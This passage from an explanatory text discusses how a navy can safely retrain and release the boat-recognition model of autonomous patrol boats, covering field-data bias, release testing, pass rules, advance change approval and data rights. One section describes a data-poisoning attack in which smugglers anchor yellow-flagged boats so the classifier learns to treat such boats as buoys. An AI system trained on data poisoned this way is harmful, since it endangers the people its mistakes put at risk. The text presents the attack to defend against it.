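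The simplest way to protect old skills is to train on the old photographs along with the new ones, if someone has kept them. Developers can also add a penalty for moving the model's parameters, θ, far from their old values. A large penalty preserves old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. Neither method guarantees that every old skill survives. Even two models trained on the same photographs from different random starting points will make somewhat different mistakes.

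### Faults that field data carry into the model

The system's own decisions affect what it records, so recordings from service can be biased training data even though they come from the right camera in the right harbour. Suppose 40% of the harbour's traffic is fishing boats. After a drift alarm, the navy keeps its autonomous boats away from the moorings, which cuts their encounters with fishing boats by two-thirds. For every 600 common craft, they now meet 133 fishing boats instead of 400, a share of 18%. If they save only the clips in which the classifier found something, they keep 98% of the common craft and 70% of the fishing boats, so the share of fishing boats in the saved clips falls to about 14%. A model retrained on those clips would learn least about the craft that caused the alarm.

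Automatic labelling makes this worse. If the old classifier labels the clips for its successor, it marks some fishing boats as open water and the new model learns the same mistake. Skippers also start to turn early once they know that the patrol boats may not give way, so the recordings contain few of the close crossings that the next model most needs in its training data.

An enemy or a smuggler can also corrupt field data on purpose, which engineers call *data poisoning*. Suppose a program ashore labels a small object as a buoy if it stays still for a week. Smugglers anchor a few old boats with yellow flags in the patrol area, and the classifier learns to associate yellow flags with buoys. Later, the patrol vessel passes a moving boat with a yellow flag as closely as its steering rules allow for a buoy. Ordinary tests won't reveal this error if no test photograph includes the flag.

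The Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to cover the data used to develop a model, because poisoned data can make the model behave unsafely in use (paragraph 197). For the patrol boat, a person should label every clip used for training, and no single craft, place or day should supply more than a small share of the images. The verification photographs should come from a source that nobody outside the team can influence.

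### Learning on the platform

A boat could also keep learning at sea. This appeals to commanders whose boats have no radio link, because the model could adjust to a new disguise without waiting for engineers ashore. But if each of ten boats updated its model daily, the fleet would use as many as 3,650 different models a year, none of them tested before use. Two identically built boats would soon behave differently in the same channel.

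Kapusta and colleagues describe learning in service as, in effect, internal drift. Any harm it causes is an update regression, because the model has changed even if the harbour has not. The British directive recommends planning how to control and assure such learning (paragraph 135), rather than forbidding it.

It is safer to let a second copy of the model learn aboard while the approved copy steers. The second copy's output goes only into the recordings. When the boat returns, engineers can test what the second copy has learned and treat it as a candidate for the next release. This gives up the fast adjustment at sea that made the idea attractive, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a classifier whose errors can kill fishermen.

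### A release procedure

The first step is to give the data and the model one version number. The record for each release should identify the photographs and labels, the training settings, the finished model, the supporting software, and the camera and computer used for testing. Paragraph 162 of JSP 936 requires configuration control of all data that influence the output, to the same standard as the AI itself. Without this record, an engineer who finds a poisoned photograph cannot tell which releases were trained on it.

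The team then goes through the hazard log and asks what the new model could change in each entry and control:

| Entry or control | Possible effect of the update | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: grey boats labelled as open water | Recognition improves, but other craft suffer | Run both models on the same recordings |
| Bias: too few skiffs in the training data | The new photographs all come from one mooring | Test at a second mooring |
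| Emergent behaviour: patrol boats weave | Boats recognise each other at a different distance and turn at a different moment | Repeat the two-boat simulations |
| Unfamiliar-image monitor | The monitor relies on the old network's internal description of images | Refit it and reset its threshold |
| Drift statistics | The old reference values no longer apply | Recalculate them with the new model |
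| Operator's stop command | Operators know the old model's blind spots | Show them the new misses |

The monitor and the drift statistics are easy to forget because their code has not changed. If the team does not update them too, they may raise alarms constantly or stop raising alarms.

The team next tests old and new behaviour, then releases the model to a few boats. Suppose the tests failed to reveal that the model now misses 4% of common craft, up from 2%. Two boats with the new model together meet about 24 common craft a day, or 480 in 20 days. The team would expect about ten misses at the old rate and 19 at the new one. If it sets an alarm at 16 misses, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the doubling. Analysts have to label all 20 days of video to count the misses.

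A partial release also creates a mixed fleet. If two of ten boats are updated, 28 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two old boats, 16 are mixed, and one consists of two updated boats. Mixed pairs need their own simulations because the previous fleet had no mixed pairs.

The old model should stay on each boat's computer so that the operator can restore it without waiting for a large download. The operator must also restore the monitor's threshold and the other settings that went with it. The harbour has changed since the official approved the old model, so restoring it does not restore the performance that was approved. The boats should therefore also return to the restrictions that applied before the update.

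The official who accepts the risk needs to see the results. Kapusta and colleagues recommend that the assurance plan include rules for requesting, reviewing and verifying changes before the system enters service, and retraining is likely to be a common change. This is good advice because a team that has just spent a month on an update is badly placed to decide how strict its review should be.

### An update that helps one harbour and harms another

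Suppose retraining raises recall for fishing boats from 70% to 90% and lowers it for common craft from 98% to 96%. The team runs both models on the same recordings:

| | Common craft | Low fishing boats |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 4,800 | 200 |
| Missed by the old model | 96 | 60 |
| Missed by the new model | 192 | 20 |
| Newly missed | 132 | 4 |
| Newly recognised | 36 | 44 |

The "newly missed" row deserves the most attention. It contains 132 common craft that the old model recognised, and an engineer who looks through them may find that most are, for instance, white motorboats seen bow-on. Comparing the two recall figures would show only a two-point fall, and two models with identical recall could miss entirely different craft.

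Whether the update is an improvement overall depends on the traffic. If *s* is the share of fishing boats, the change in overall recall, in percentage points, is:

20*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 22*s* − 2

This is zero when *s* is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Share of fishing boats | Old recall | New recall | Misses per 1,000 craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (developers' test) | 96.9% | 95.8% | 31 → 42 |
| 9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | No change |
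| 40% (patrol area) | 86.8% | 93.6% | 132 → 64 |

In the patrol area, the update would prevent about half the expected collisions. The collision probability over a boat's service life would fall from 0.0026 to 0.0013, which still counts as *occasional*, so the risk would remain High. A second port, where most of the traffic is yachts, would be safer with the old model.

The decision also depends on the rule that the team chose beforehand:

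| Pass rule | Decision on the update |
|---|---|
| Overall recall must not fall on the developers' test | Reject |
| Overall recall must not fall in the patrol area | Accept |
| No type of craft may lose more than one point | Reject |
| Every type must reach at least 90% | Accept |
| Every type must reach 99%, the original requirement | Reject, but the old model fails too |

The one-point rule protects people from being put at greater risk without anyone deciding that they should be. But if the team applied it mechanically, fishermen would be left with a model that misses three in ten of their boats. The team should therefore use the rule to stop an automatic release and send the decision to the accepting official, who can see that the update doubles the risk to yacht crews and cuts the risk to fishermen by two-thirds.

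The boat can avoid this trade if its computer can run both models and it gives way when either reports a small craft. It will then miss at most 2% of common craft and at most 10% of fishing boats, which is at most 5.2% of all craft in the patrol area. However, it will also make the needless turns that either model would cause, and the hazard analysis showed that turning for a skiff that isn't there can put the boat in a water taxi's path.

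A one-point rule also needs a large test, and two hundred fishing boats are too few. The two models disagreed on 3.5% of common craft (168 of 4,800). At that rate, the team would need about 950 encounters with a type of craft to rule out a one-point fall with 95% confidence, even if both models missed the same number.

### Full reapproval, advance approval and expiry dates

The strictest approach treats every update as a new system. This suits a new camera, a new harbour or a different kind of model, but it is unworkable for monthly retraining because each model would be out of date before a three-month review ended. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts platforms that armed forces buy over decades with AI models that may need updating within hours. Incremental certification is one remedy, and the paper proposes that Europe demonstrate it between 2027 and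 2029, which is too late for a project that needs to update its boats this winter.

American medical-device regulation offers a more practical approach. Since 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what harm they could do. It may then release changes that fit the plan without submitting a new application.

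A plan for the patrol boat could allow retraining with the same type of camera, the same four labels and the same harbour, provided that recall falls by no more than one point for any type of craft and that two boats try the model first. The update above would fall outside that plan and go back to the official. The team must compare each update with the originally approved model as well as the latest one. Otherwise, five updates that each lowered recall for yachts by 0.9 points would all pass, even though together they would reduce it from 98% to 93.5%. The team also needs fresh test photographs from time to time, because a test that developers reuse is no longer independent.

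The medical comparison has limits. Hospitals do not usually face an enemy who manipulates the software's inputs to defeat it. The medical regulator is also independent of both manufacturer and hospital, whereas in defence the service that wants the update often also approves it.

U.S. policy already leaves some room for approving updates in advance. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the reviewers approved. The Department of Defense also requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A project could therefore ask the reviewers at the outset to approve retraining within set limits.

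For Britain, CSIS recommends an accelerated route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operational domain. Material changes, such as a new architecture, a new domain or a different risk profile, would still undergo full requalification. The patrol boat's update counts as routine under this definition, because it is retraining on fresh data within the same domain, but it makes the model miss common craft twice as often. This change in risk profile appears only in the test results. The project should therefore compare the old and new behaviour before deciding which route an update takes, whatever the engineers intended to change.

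A model can also become unsafe when nobody has changed it, and putting an expiry date on the evidence behind its approval addresses this. An approval might lapse after six months or 20,000 encounters, whichever comes first. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessment at regular intervals as well as after major changes. But approvals may expire in the middle of an operation, when commanders will extend them as a formality. At first, therefore, expiry should only slow the boats, as a missed outside check does.

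A recent American memorandum combines some of these ideas for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 and told officials to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The ban covers the same "system, configuration and use case", according to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A team that lists the model's version as part of the configuration can therefore argue that a retrained model can be reviewed again. The team should quote the corrected copy of the guidance. On 10 November, Vincent's (2026)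 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reported its release.

### What delay costs

Delaying an update also carries a safety risk. Ten boats that each meet 20 craft a day meet 6,000 in 30 days. In the patrol area, the old model would miss 792 of them and the new one 384, so a 30-day delay would mean 408 more misses.

Suppose the team skips the tests and the update is faulty. The new model misses 30% of craft for 14 days before monitoring detects the fault, which is 470 more misses than the old model would have had. On these figures, immediate release causes fewer misses on average than testing first, unless nearly half of all updates are faulty.

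This calculation doesn't justify skipping the tests, because it assumes that a sound update would have the recall figures above, and the team knows those figures only because it ran tests. It also leaves out rare, severe faults such as a poisoned model. It does support doing the quicker tests first. Running both models on recorded video might take two days and would expose most large regressions, whereas repeating every trial at sea might take a month. The team can release the update to two boats after the video tests and continue the sea trials in parallel.

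In peacetime, the navy can also reduce the harm from delay by keeping its drift restrictions in place until the update is ready, but it may not have that option in combat. Sofia and colleagues cite field experience in Ukraine as evidence that fast software changes can influence battlefield outcomes within months. The claim is plausible, although their institute, fortiss, offers to build such technology. A commander losing boats every day to a new enemy disguise may reasonably accept an update after the two-day test alone, as long as the log records which tests are missing and who accepted the update without them.

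### Rights to the data and the model

The navy can do none of this unless it can obtain both the photographs and the model. CSIS finds that the Ministry's standard contract conditions were developed for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. CSIS recommends specific rights to each, with copies held by a neutral third party in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

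American policy has become firmer on this. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires contracts to secure enough intellectual property and data rights for long-term maintenance and modification, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. It also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule is meant for AI tools that help programmers, so the patrol boat's contract should require the same record for the classifier itself.

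Suppliers also make changes the navy did not request. A firm may replace the general-purpose model underlying its classifier, or send a camera update that sharpens every image. CSIS wants contracts to set a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service, and to require the supplier to disclose the models and components it builds on, both at award and after any material change. The patrol boat's contract should go further and forbid any change to the model or camera software until the navy has run its own comparison.

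The navy should own the verification photographs in any case, so that it can compare two versions of a supplier's model without seeing the weights of either. If the new version performed worse, the navy could refuse the update, even though it could not explain the regression.

The American study *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* checks for these controls in the planning rules for the Pentagon's software pathway. It applies the same documents to an invented AI targeting programme and an ordinary flight-planning program, and rates the guidance for each stage as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting programme, only the guidance on testing was rated explicit, and only when supplementary AI guidance was counted. The guidance on data rights, traceability, management in service and human oversight was all rated partial.

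Two of the gaps directly affect updates. The rules do not clearly require a record that links each release to its data, training settings and weights. Without that record, a programme may be unable to tell a poisoned dataset from a software attack, or to return confidently to an earlier version. The rules also only partly specify drift detection and the triggers for retraining. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight-planning program, which suggests that the gaps come from the learned component rather than from loose rules in general.

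One analyst did all the rating, and the study covers planning documents rather than real programmes. Its list of documents dates from November 2025, before the new software instruction. The study is good evidence that a programme office could follow the rules and still lack a way to return to the previous model, but it does not show how many offices are in that position.

### Who will run the tests

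Frequent updates require testers as well as rights. Britain's AI Model Arena, a recently launched Ministry of Defence facility, evaluates models in realistic mission settings, with varied inputs and adversarial conditions instead of a fixed set of test images. CSIS describes it as a working pilot that lacks permanent status, a published plan and a defined way to use its results in checks after deployment. CSIS recommends funding the Arena permanently, providing secure facilities for classified models, and comparing models' performance in service with their Arena results, with a new evaluation if performance falls short.

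The Arena is now used mainly to inform purchases, and testing updates there would add greatly to its work. If the armed forces had 50 fielded models and retrained each one monthly, they would produce 600 new versions a year. At three days per evaluation, testing them would take 1,800 days, enough work for more than seven teams each working 250 days a year. Most routine comparisons would therefore have to run automatically within each project, with the Arena testing updates that fail a pass rule or change the operational domain.

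CSIS also wants contracts to fund monitoring, retraining and evaluation from a protected budget. Before it signs, the patrol boat's project should price at least one full update a year, including labelling and days at sea. A navy that has paid only for the first model will be tempted to keep using it after the fishing fleet has changed.
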